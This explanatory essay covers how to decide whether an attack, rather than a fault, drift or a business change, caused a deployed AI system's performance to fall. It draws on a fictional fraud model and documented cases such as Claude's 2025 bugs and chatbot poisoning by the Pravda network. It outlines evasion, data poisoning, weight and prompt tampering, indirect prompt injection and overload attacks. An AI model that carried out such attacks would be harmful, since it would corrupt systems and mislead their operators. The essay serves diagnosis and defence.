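# Deciding whether an attack caused an AI system's performance to fall

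## What the question asks and which causes compete

AI systems often get worse after they are deployed. A fraud detector begins to miss frauds it used to catch, or a chatbot starts giving strange answers to familiar questions. Engineers call this degradation, meaning a measured worsening of a deployed system's behaviour compared with its own earlier level. The cause is usually ordinary, such as a broken data feed, a change in customers or a faulty software update. Sometimes the cause is an attack, a deliberate act by an outsider or an insider to change the system's behaviour against its operator's wishes. Quite often several of these happen in the same month, and someone has to work out which of them caused the degradation.

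The knowledge needed to decide whether an attack caused an AI system's performance to fall is spread across several fields. Researchers in adversarial machine learning study attacks. Drift researchers study changes in data over time, and mostly assume that nobody causes them on purpose. Industrial control engineers have directly asked how to tell an attack from a technical failure, in floodgates and other systems. Investigators in the young field of AI forensics examine AI systems after an incident. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) propose a process for such investigations, but say it has not yet been tested on real ones.

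An invented firm takes payments through a website and an app and runs one fraud model over both. The model used to catch 90% of the 1,000 web frauds that arrived each week. It now catches 78% of the same number, so it misses 220 a week instead of 100. In the same month, the firm entered a new market, a data feed that supplies the model failed, and criminals ran a campaign against the web channel only. In the latest week, the campaign accounted for 100 of the 1,000 web frauds, each designed to get past the model. The security team will want to talk about the campaign and the data engineers about the feed, and both problems are real.

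### Four questions that people run together

Deciding whether an attack caused a fall in performance involves four questions. Has performance fallen at all? Was there an attack? Did the attack cause any of the fall? If so, how much of it? Answering yes to one question does not settle the next.

Investigators can easily skip checking that performance fell at all. *Causely* (2026), a benchmark study by the vendor of a diagnostic tool, describes a test in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was asked for the root cause of an incident that had never happened. Codex found connection errors in the checkout logs and plausibly attributed them to the restart of a product-catalogue service 74 minutes earlier. The vendor sells a remedy for this failure, so its success rates should be treated with some caution. But the mistake is a familiar one, because the logs of a large system nearly always contain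 something odd. The fraud firm can rule out chance, because its catch rate fell by twelve percentage points. If frauds are independent, chance typically moves a 90% catch rate over 1,000 cases by only about one point (√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095).

An attack can also be real and harmless. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that an intern had used malicious code to disrupt the training of one of its models, but said the incident had no impact on the project or the business (Lv, *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*). Rumours put the damage far higher. TechNode (2024) relayed a message claiming that the incident involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and losses in the tens of millions of dollars, and Fortune (2024) found posts alleging losses of up to $10 million. Only the company vouches for "no impact", and it had every reason to play the matter down.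 The sabotage also affected a model in training rather than one in service. Still, ByteDance's account is consistent, because a firm can confirm an attack and identify the attacker even if the attack had no effect.

More often the attack is real and people dispute its effect. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites. They copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, apparently to influence chatbots more than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) sent 13 prompts from two cities to four chatbots. UTS (2025), the university in Sydney, quotes the study as finding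 that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little, rather than manipulation.

The two percentages come from different prompts and different sets of chatbots, so neither refutes the other. Each was also measured at only one time, so neither shows a decline without an earlier measurement to compare it with. The two explanations can also both be true. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research which found that hostile states may be targeting data voids. If they are, a false answer requires both the void and the planted text, and it makes little sense to ask which one caused it.

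The fraud firm's numbers also rule out the simplest explanation, that the campaign's evasive frauds caused the whole fall. Even if all 100 of those frauds got through, the model still missed 120 of the other 900, and at its old rate it would have missed about 90.

Measuring how much each cause contributed requires separate methods. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) distinguishes which parts of the data have shifted from how much each shift contributed to the loss of performance, a distinction that monitoring tools tend to blur. Many shifts have no effect on a given model, and some improve it. This information is lost when a record allows only one cause per incident. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a study of security incidents that involve AI agents, labelers choose from eleven root causes, and where two fit they keep the one closest to the agent's decision. That rule is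 sensible for sorting incidents, but counting the resulting labels would give the wrong answer about how often an attack and a fault combine.

None of the four questions is about who the attacker is. The word "attribution" obscures this, because security specialists use it for naming a culprit and machine-learning researchers use it for tracing a shift to its source. Either can easily be known without the other. ByteDance knew who the culprit was and reported no damage, while the fraud firm might establish that the campaign lowered its model's performance by several points without ever learning who was behind it.

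### Attacks that can lower performance

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes attacks on the integrity or availability of a predictive AI system as deliberate interference with it, and leaves ordinary design and implementation flaws out of its catalogue. The attacks that could explain a fall in performance are evasion, poisoning, tampering, planted instructions and overload. Other attacks, such as copying a model by querying it or extracting private records from it, may do serious harm without changing its accuracy.

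Evasion means crafting inputs that a working model gets wrong. The campaign against the fraud firm is evasion. The attacker sends queries as a customer would, without breaking into the system or changing the model. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven kinds of intentional failure and classifies seven of them, including evasion and poisoning, as violating no access rule in the traditional sense.

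Poisoning corrupts the data that a model learns from or retrieves, and small amounts can be enough. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on doses of the blood thinner warfarin in which malicious records, at a poisoning rate of 8%, changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. Evasion can also turn into poisoning with no further effort from the attacker. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* describes how this happens in systems that detect network intrusions. Operators retrain the model on recent traffic to keep it up to date, the traffic includes inputs that attackers designed to evade detection, and the retrained model performs worse. The fraud firm runs the same risk if it labels the campaign's undetected frauds as honest payments and then retrains.

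Tampering requires access to the system. An insider or an intruder may alter a model's weights (the numbers it has learned) or edit the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Attackers can also compromise a model before its operator downloads it.

An AI system that reads outside text, such as an assistant that fetches web pages or emails, may come across instructions that an attacker has planted there, and may follow them. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and lists it under attacks on availability, integrity and privacy.

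Overload exhausts the computing resources a model runs on without changing the model itself. *Denial of AI Service*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by MITRE, an American research organisation, covers both floods of requests and single inputs that force a system into heavy, useless computation. Users then wait longer or get no answer. Accuracy can also drop if the operator has set a cruder model to take over under load.

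In most of these cases the fall in performance is a by-product. Fraudsters want money, and the catch rate drops because they succeed in getting it. But MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* covers adversaries whose goal is the fall itself. They feed a model bad inputs to wear down confidence in it, and the victim spends time and money repairing the system and doing its work by hand.

### The other causes

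The simplest explanation is a change in measurement. If the fraud firm had started counting disputed subscriptions as fraud this month, its catch rate could drop even though the model behaved exactly as before. In that case, the model's performance would not have fallen.

A fault is an unintended failure of software, hardware or a data feed. Some engineering papers use the word more broadly. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of computer-controlled physical machines, counts attacks as faults. Even without an attack, systems in which AI models take actions can fail in many ways. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) collects 13,602 documented faults from 40 such systems and sorts the 385 it analyzes into 34 types in 14 categories. These are counts of reports, so they don't show how often faults lower performance.

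Data feeds deserve separate attention because their failures are easy to miss. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts which customers will leave a company. An error in reading the raw logs makes customers look less active than they are, and a failed job leaves the model with outdated figures. In both cases the model keeps producing predictions in the usual format, but from wrong inputs.

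Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, whatever the cause. An attack can produce drift, so "it was drift" is not an alternative to "it was an attack", though people often offer it as one. The competing explanation is natural drift, caused by things like seasons, fashions or an ageing population of customers. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) argues that the drift detectors of the time could not separate real changes from changes that an attacker had simulated, and presents a detector meant to do better. It also describes attackers who inject false data during a genuine change, so that a model adapting to the change receives contradictory data. The poison and the natural drift then each affect how much damage the other does.

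A business change is a legitimate change in customers, products, prices, rules or use that alters what the system has to do, such as the fraud firm's new market. In the customer-retention example of Leest and colleagues, a new policy on whom to contact sends a different set of people to the model that ranks promotions, and the model may be unable to handle them. Bulusu gives the physical example of drones that carry a new load while the control software keeps its old settings. A drone may then become unstable even though no part is broken and no one is attacking it.

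Many of the possible causes look alike from outside. VentureBeat gives the example of a fraud model that has always flagged 1% of transactions and suddenly flags 5%, or 0.1%. The change might mean a new kind of attack or a change in what honest customers do. Even without an attack, the same shift in the data can come from a changed population or a damaged feed, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). The shift alone does not show whether the model got worse. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want every list of possible causes to include a null hypothesis, that the model functioned as built and did harm without any attack.

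### Borderline cases

An attack is defined by intent, which is hard to see. ByteDance's intern carried out an attack because, according to the company, he or she wrote code to disrupt a system. An engineer who skips the approval process to fix a problem before the weekend, and breaks something, has caused a fault. Both unauthorised changes leave the same entry in the change log. Checking for authorisation doesn't separate attacks from faults, because an evasion attack requires no unauthorised access and someone who does breach access controls may mean well. When xAI blamed an unauthorised modification for its Grok chatbot's behaviour in May 2025, that description didn't make clear whether the change was an attack or a fault. An investigator who cannot establish intent can still measure the change's effects, and should record the intent as unknown.

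Customers who game a rule are harder to classify. Suppose shoppers learn that payments over a certain size trigger a delay, so they begin to split their purchases. They are changing the model's inputs on purpose, and the model does worse because it was trained on unsplit purchases. But they are honest buyers acting within the shop's terms. A workable but imperfect test is whether the person is trying to get a wrong decision. The shoppers want genuine payments approved, which is the correct decision, so their behaviour belongs with business change or natural drift. A thief who splits a stolen sum to stay under the same limit is evading the model, because approving those payments would be wrong.

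Fraudsters may also adapt to something other than the model. If banks tighten the checks on stolen cards, thieves may move to hijacked accounts, and a fraud model trained on few examples of hijacked accounts will miss them. The thieves act deliberately, but this is natural drift because none of them aimed at the model. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, makes the same distinction between chatbots that repeat propaganda because it has spread widely enough to reach their search results and those that repeat it because someone deliberately set out to corrupt them.

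The answer depends a good deal on where an operator draws these lines. A fraud team that calls every new trick an attack will conclude that attacks caused almost every fall in performance. It is better to settle the definition before looking at the numbers and, if a borderline case accounts for much of the fall, to report the result both counting and not counting that case as an attack.

### The baseline and the confounder

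Saying that an attack caused part of a fall in performance means comparing the actual performance with a baseline, which is the performance one would expect over the same period with no attack and all other causes still in place. For the fraud firm, the baseline is the rate at which the web channel would have caught frauds in the latest week with the new market open and the feed down, but without the campaign. The earlier rate of 90% is not the right baseline because it comes from a month when the feed was working and the new market had not opened.

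Call this rate B, in percent. The total fall then splits into two parts:

90 − 78 = (90 − B) + (B − 78)

Performance fell from 90 to 78, and B is what it would have been without the attack. Other causes account for 90 − B of the fall and the attack accounts for B − 78, so the attack's share is (B − 78) / 12. If B is 90, the attack explains the whole fall, and if B is 78, it explains none of it. Nobody can observe B, so the firm has to estimate it, and most of the difficulty in deciding whether the attack caused the fall comes from making that estimate.

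B can also lie above 90, because some shifts improve a model's performance, as *Why did the Model Fail?* notes. If the month's other changes would have lifted the catch rate to 92%, the attack lowered it by 14 points, although the chart shows a loss of 12. An attack can also do damage when the chart shows no fall at all, if other changes improve performance enough to offset it.

A confounder affects both the attack activity and the system's performance, which makes them move together. The new market could be one because its opening may attract criminals, who expect weak checks in an unfamiliar place, and also brings customers whose habits the model has never seen. Attacks would then rise and the catch rate would drop in the same weeks even if the model stopped every attack. If the feed failed for unrelated reasons and the criminals never noticed, the outage is a competing cause that coincided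 with the attacks. It becomes a confounder only if it also drew criminals in, for example because they were probing the site and found that more of their attempts succeeded. If the attackers themselves brought the feed down, the damage from the outage would count as part of the attack's effect.

Some confounders never appear in the data. Leest and colleagues give recent product releases as an example. When the known outside factors fail to explain a shift, they leave the cause undetermined, because it could be a hidden confounder or an internal fault.

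### What a wrong answer costs

Different causes need different remedies, and the wrong remedy can be worse than none. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) shows this in a setting without an attacker. It distinguishes problems in the running system, such as a worn sensor, from problems with the training, such as an environment missing from the training data. In its experiments, a comparison system failed after mistaking one kind of cause for another, and the method under test eliminated those failures.

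A wrong diagnosis matters more when there may be an attacker. Retraining is the standard response to natural drift, but if the new data are poisoned, it puts the poison into the model. Korycki and Krawczyk warn against the opposite mistake, since a system that treats all unfamiliar data as hostile can't adapt to real change. For the fraud firm, that would mean turning away honest customers in the market it has just paid to enter.

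Overlooking an attack may be the more common mistake. IBM's *From SOC to AI-SOC*, an opinion piece about corporate security teams, claims that firms almost always treat odd model behaviour as an engineering problem and never ask whether somebody is behind it. The claim is unproven, since the piece gives no figures and IBM sells security services. But it is plausible, because the people who notice a falling catch rate are usually the people who maintain the model, and they look first for problems they know how to fix.

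Suppose the fraud firm's engineers repair the feed, see the catch rate partly recover, and close the case. The campaign continues, and the attackers now know what works. Now suppose the security team takes the case first and spends a month tracing the accounts behind the 100 frauds. The feed stays broken for that month, and ordinary thieves who have never thought about the model get through because of it.

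## Checking the ordinary causes first

Six checks cover most of the ordinary causes of a fall in performance. Investigators should check the measurement first, because a mistake there makes every later check unreliable, and then check recent changes, stored inputs, servers, data feeds and customers. They should finish all six even if an early one finds a fault, because there may be others. Before repairing anything, they should copy the logs, the model files and the recent inputs, because a repair can erase the evidence of an attack.

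### Has the measurement changed?

A fraud model's catch rate depends on labels, the later verdicts on which payments were fraudulent, and these often arrive late. The fraud firm knows at once which payments its model blocked, but it learns of most missed frauds only when cardholders dispute them, perhaps weeks later. A recent week's catch rate therefore looks higher than it was. If only half of the 220 missed frauds had been reported, the firm would count 780 caught out of 890, or 88%, so late labels would hide this fall rather than produce it. But if labels suddenly arrive faster, for example because a bank has cleared a backlog of disputes, the catch rate can appear to fall when it hasn't. The remedy is to measure each week's catch rate the same number of days after the week ended.

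If the metric has changed, the firm can also recalculate the old weeks under the new definition. If the fall disappears, the model's performance never changed. Many teams label only some of their cases, so the catch rate will also change if reviewers switch from random cases to suspicious ones, even when the model stays the same.

Checking a chart every day also produces false alarms. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (2020), Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues simulated data that never changed and tested them again after each new observation from the twentieth to the hundredth. A test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time raised at least one in about 23% of the runs. If each of the 81 tests had used fresh data, that would have risen to 1 − 0.95⁸¹, or about 98%. Ackerman and colleagues recommend a method whose threshold rises as the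 data accumulate, which keeps the risk of a false alarm constant at each step. A two-point dip noticed after three months of daily checking might well be chance, but a fall of 12 points over 1,000 frauds is much too large for repeated checking to explain.

### Does a recent change explain it?

The change log should list everything people have altered, including code, models, prompts, thresholds and database permissions. Investigators look for entries from shortly before the fall and then try a rollback, restoring the earlier version. If performance recovers, the change probably caused the fall. Rolling back half of the servers is better than rolling back all of them, because both halves then face the same customers and attackers. If the fraud firm rolled back every server on the day the campaign happened to stop, it would wrongly credit the rollback with the recovery.

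A rollback ended a false alarm about an attack at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. When much of its network failed on November 18, 2025, its engineers suspected an enormous denial-of-service attack. Computer Weekly reports that the network had briefly seemed to recover, and that the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence. The cause was a change to database permissions, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack*. The change disrupted a file that supplies the machine-learning system Cloudflare uses to recognise bots. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that reads it, which made that software fail. Cloudflare says that its engineers replaced the file with an earlier version and that core traffic was largely back to normal by 14:30. The engineers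 had mistaken an engineering problem for an attack, the reverse of the error IBM complained about.

If rolling back a change restores performance, that change caused the drop, but it could still have been deliberate, since rolling back an insider's sabotage would also restore performance. If performance doesn't recover, the change may still be the cause. For example, if faulty code wrote bad records and the model has since learned from them, restoring the old code won't repair the model.

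The log also helps only if somebody suspects the right entry. In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex had got worse. Tibo (2025), reporting for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, said it had found no single large cause, only shifts in behaviour over time and several smaller problems. In January 2026 Fitch, an outside developer, traced one fault to a change meant to harden the program's security. According to Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the fault had been in users' hands since October 1. The change had been on record for a month when OpenAI published its findings, but Fitch reports that the fault appeared only in release builds and on certain users' set-ups, and gave no obvious error message.

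### Does a replay reproduce the fall?

Replay means running stored inputs again through a chosen version of the system. Investigators should run both old and recent inputs through both the old and the current version. If the current version does worse than the old one on the same old inputs, the system itself has changed, through tampering, a bad release or a bad round of training. If the two versions do equally well on old inputs and equally badly on recent ones, the inputs have changed, and the remaining possible causes are a business change, natural drift, a broken feed and evasion.

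Suppose the fraud firm's current version still catches 90% of last month's frauds, and last month's version catches only 78% of this week's. Then the model hasn't got worse, so the firm can stop looking for a bad release and examine how this week's payments differ from last month's.

If engineers store both the raw records and the processed values that the model received, they can rebuild the processed values from the raw records and compare the two versions. A mismatch suggests a problem in the feed or in the code that prepares the data. Engineers can also rerun the model on the stored data, removing one suspected cause at a time, to measure how large each effect was.

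Replay is harder with language models because the same prompt can produce different answers. Each prompt needs many runs, since one good answer from the old version and one bad answer from the new one don't show that performance fell. Replay can also miss a fault that depends on the live environment. If the system performs well in replay but badly in live use, the next step is to examine the parts of the live setup that the replay left out.

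### Do results differ by server, chip or region?

Large services spread requests over many machines. If they assign requests at random, every machine gets the same mixture of customers and attackers, so any difference in performance must come from the machines themselves. Likely causes are a half-finished software rollout, a faulty server or a compiler error that affects only one type of chip. If all the machines perform equally badly, the cause is in something they share, such as the model, the feed or the inputs.

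Regions are harder to compare because their customers differ, and an attack may target only one of them. Sending identical inputs to every region avoids this problem. Records of which machine answered each request are essential, but a firm may not start keeping them until it needs them. *Is CodeX Getting Dumber?*, a post on the blog of the software vendor Apidog, reports that OpenAI began linking users' complaints to particular clusters and hardware during the Codex investigation, and that it retired some older hardware.

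Hardware can also fail without reporting an error. A chip miscalculates, or a memory cell changes its value, and the program carries on with the wrong number. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and manufacturing defects, ageing and stray radiation can all cause it. One wrong value among the many in a neural network may have no visible effect, or it may spoil every answer from that machine. To find these faults, engineers run fixed inputs on each machine and compare the results with known correct ones. If a machine still makes errors after engineers reload the model, its hardware is faulty. If the same errors appear when another machine runs the same model file, something has corrupted or altered the file.

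According to *GPUThor* (2026), *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that an attacker can also induce memory errors in an Nvidia graphics processor, and that these errors lowered the accuracy of machine-learning models. Finding memory errors therefore traces the fall in performance to the hardware but doesn't show whether anyone caused the errors.

### Are the data feeds complete?

The software around a model usually fills a gap in a feed with a default or an outdated value, so engineers have to look for the gap themselves. They compare the number of records arriving each hour, the share of values that are missing or equal to the default, and the age of the newest record with their usual levels. Too much data can be as harmful as too little, as the doubled file at Cloudflare showed.

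The fraud firm knows that a feed failed, but it still has to find out when the feed failed, which payments this affected, and what the model received instead. It can then compare catch rates for similar frauds scored with and without the missing data. If the rate is normal with the data and low without them, the feed failure caused some of the drop. The result would be the same whether the feed broke by accident or someone broke it, so the firm also needs to find out why it failed.

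### Has the mix of customers changed?

A model can handle every kind of payment as well as before and still have a lower overall catch rate if more of its cases now come from a group on which it was always weaker. To check for this, investigators calculate the catch rate within each group, then combine those rates, weighting each group by its share of the new mix.

The fraud model catches 90% of frauds in the old market and 80% in the new one. The old market now supplies 70% of the web frauds and the new market 30%. With nothing else wrong, the overall rate would be

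0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 63 + 24 = 87

The business change alone therefore accounts for 3 of the 12 points lost, or 30 of the 120 extra misses per 1,000 frauds. The other 9 points could come from the feed, the campaign or a cause nobody has thought of, so an unexplained remainder does not prove an attack.

The 80% should describe the new market with the feed working and no campaign. If the firm took the rate from the latest week, it would attribute damage from the outage and the criminals to the business change. If the market opened before the feed failed, the days in between would give a cleaner figure. If the 80% rests on 300 frauds, its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300), or about 2.3 points. Because the new market has a weight of 30%, the 3-point drop has a standard error of about 0.7 points and a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 4.4 points.

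Very fine groups contain too few frauds to give reliable rates. If criminals register their accounts in the new market, their frauds also inflate its 30% share. The firm should set aside any frauds it can link to the campaign before it reweights, or it will mistake part of the attack for a change in customers.

Each check can give a result that points to an ordinary cause, but an attack could also produce any such result.

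| Check | Result | Ordinary cause it points to | Attack that could look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The fall disappears when both periods use the same labels, metric and sample | A change in measurement, with no real fall | False labels planted by an attacker |
| Change log and rollback | Performance recovers only on the servers that went back | A faulty release or setting | Sabotage by an insider, or a tampered update |
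| Replay of old inputs | The current version does worse than the old one | A bad release or bad training | Poisoned training data or altered weights |
| Replay of recent inputs | Both versions do equally badly, though both still do well on old inputs | Business change, natural drift or a broken feed | Evasion |
| Servers, chips and regions | Identical inputs give worse results on some machines | Faulty hardware, compiler or routing | Tampering with those machines, or induced memory errors |
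| Data feeds | Performance is low only where data are missing, late or duplicated | A feed fault | Someone cutting off or falsifying the feed |
| Customer mix | Rates within each group hold steady while the mix shifts | Business change | Fake customers who swell one group |

### Three bugs at once: Claude in 2025

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of degradation with ordinary causes. One of them, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes three separate bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

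| Bug | Models | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out by September 18 |
| Output corruption | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25 to 28 |
| Output corruption | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, and apparently Opus 3 | From August 25 or 26; Anthropic rolled it back on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

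For about a week, from August 26 to September 2, all three bugs were active.

The routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced load across its servers misrouted many more, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. It affected far fewer requests on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some people had a bad experience throughout while others noticed nothing.

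The output corruption came from a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that did not belong, so Thai characters could appear in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic does not say what share of requests this bug or the compiler bug affected, but says that neither affected the outside platforms.

The compiler bug was the hardest to find. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find those words, and it sometimes returned completely wrong results. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem that also hid these errors. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, so the removal would have looked like an improvement in the change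 log.

Replaying prompts was little help with the compiler bug because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. The bug's behaviour depended on how many requests the chip processed together, on the operations that ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 and rolled the change back there as a precaution, so the bug is only suspected to have affected that model.

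Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to small groups of users first, but none of this caught the decline that users were reporting. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so many errors didn't show up in the scores, and the evaluations were also noisy. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody immediately connected the two. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes an outside commenter, Mike Hearn, who pointed to a simpler gap, the apparent absence of unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code).

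Users correctly noticed that Claude had got worse, even if they misidentified the cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports speculation that the company was throttling results or had quietly changed its models. Anthropic denies that it ever reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Throttling was a reasonable theory, because it would also produce a decline that came and went and affected some people more than others.

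The investigation could easily have stopped too early. On September 9, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs as resolved and left reports about Opus 4.1 open. The postmortem eight days later described three bugs.

### Claude Code in 2026

In March 2026, Claude Code users began to complain again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three product changes outside the model.

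On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits were making the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7. On March 26 it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, and withdrew it four days later.

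The bug in clearing old reasoning got past code reviews, automatic tests and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found its effect only when they rolled back Claude's standing instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

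By Anthropic's dates, only the first two of the three changes overlapped, for 12 days, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes all three as overlapping. Between April 10 and April 16, none of the three was active for users who had installed the update, so any of them who tested Claude Code then would have found it working normally.

In each year, three ordinary causes affected different users at different times, and the company's evaluations missed them, but users' reports exposed them. In 2025 the faults were in the servers, so comparing machines and platforms could expose them. In 2026 Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use the models directly, was unaffected, so sending the same task through the API and through Claude Code could show whether the fault lay in the model or in the software around it. In *An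 update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Willison (2026) likewise wrote that the complaints had real causes but that the models were not to blame.

There was also more reason to suspect deliberate degradation in 2026. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, yet it chose a lower setting that it knew was slightly worse, and told users so in a message inside the product. That was a business change, separate from the fault in clearing old reasoning. Many users suspected neither cause and assumed the problem was their own, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026).

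Both accounts come from a company that would surely rather admit to bugs than to limiting quality on purpose. Outsiders can't inspect its servers, but they can test the system's outputs.

### Models that someone else hosts

Many firms rent a language model over the internet and never see its change log. The provider may replace the model, compress it to save money or edit its hidden instructions without telling anyone. A customer can still find out whether something has changed by comparing answers from before and after the fall in performance.

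In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard statistical problem: do two samples of text come from the same source? The customer collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted reference P and from the service under test Q. The reference may be a public copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. The test scores the similarity k of two answers by counting the positions at which they match, and then calculates

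distance = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

If both samples come from the same source, answers resemble each other as much between the samples as within them, and the distance is close to zero. To judge whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and count how often the shuffled samples are at least as far apart. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. Gao and colleagues examined 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of the model Meta had released.

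A model can change without getting worse. On a set of coding problems, the distance between models explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. A customer who detects a change still has to run its own labelled cases to see whether the change made performance worse.

Later methods are much cheaper, so constant monitoring is possible. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token (a word or part of a word), and record the probabilities that some services report for the candidate tokens. These values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages. Hourly monitoring costs an estimated $0.14 a year at the prices of one OpenAI model, against $146 for the test of Gao and colleagues. The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and flagged 37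 suspected changes. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

Only 23% of reachable services reported the necessary probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a method that doesn't need them. They set the model to its least random setting, at which most prompts always produce the same first word, and look for prompts on which two first words are almost tied. On such a prompt the model alternates between the two, and even a tiny change to its weights can break the tie. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

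A customer who buys access through a reseller may also pay for one model and receive a cheaper one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test for this by repeatedly asking a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they tend to pick, and 250 requests, which cost less than five cents, are usually enough to detect a complete substitution. Finding no substitution is weaker evidence than finding one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test of Gao and colleagues to resellers, warns that passing it does not prove the service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts it uses.

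None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. Chauvin and colleagues say that their test cannot distinguish new infrastructure from a new model, and Miao and colleagues found that a change of settings alone can trigger an alarm. An attack on the provider could also trigger an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of the Grok chatbot on X. According to the accounts they cite, rogue employees caused two and a bad update caused the third. A customer watching only the output could not have told these causes apart.

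A detected change gives the customer a date and a reason to question the provider. Detecting a change requires a trusted reference. Without a public copy of the model, the customer needs answers collected before performance fell, because answers collected afterwards would all come from the changed model.

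## Looking for traces that an attack leaves

The change in customers explains three of the twelve points that the fraud firm lost. The other nine could have any cause, so the firm needs evidence of an attack before it can blame the campaign for any of them. That evidence may be in the inputs, the training data or the system's logs. A trace is evidence of an attack only if attacks leave it more often than innocent causes do, so investigators have to ask what else could have left each trace they find.

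### Why an alarm does not identify the cause

Many firms already run two kinds of alarm. A drift alarm goes off when a batch of recent inputs differs too much from the training data, and an unusual-input alarm goes off when a single input does. The same alarm can go off because customers in the new market pay in ways that were absent from the training data, because a failed feed fills a field with default values that used to be rare, or because criminals put together payments with odd combinations of features. The alarm can also miss an attack, because a fraudulent payment that closely imitates an honest one differs little from the training data.

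It doesn't help to break drift into its mathematical parts. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, a paper on drift in security data, use the standard formula for the probability of meeting an input x with the correct answer y at time t:

P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) × P_t(y | x)

A model's performance can fall because of a change in how common each kind of input is, or in how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. The second kind of change is usually worse, because the rule the model learned no longer holds. Both kinds can happen naturally or result from an attack. In fraud detection, for example, expanding into a new market changes the mix of payments, and so does a burst of attack inputs. A new refund policy can change which payments count as fraud, and false labels in the training data have much the same effect.

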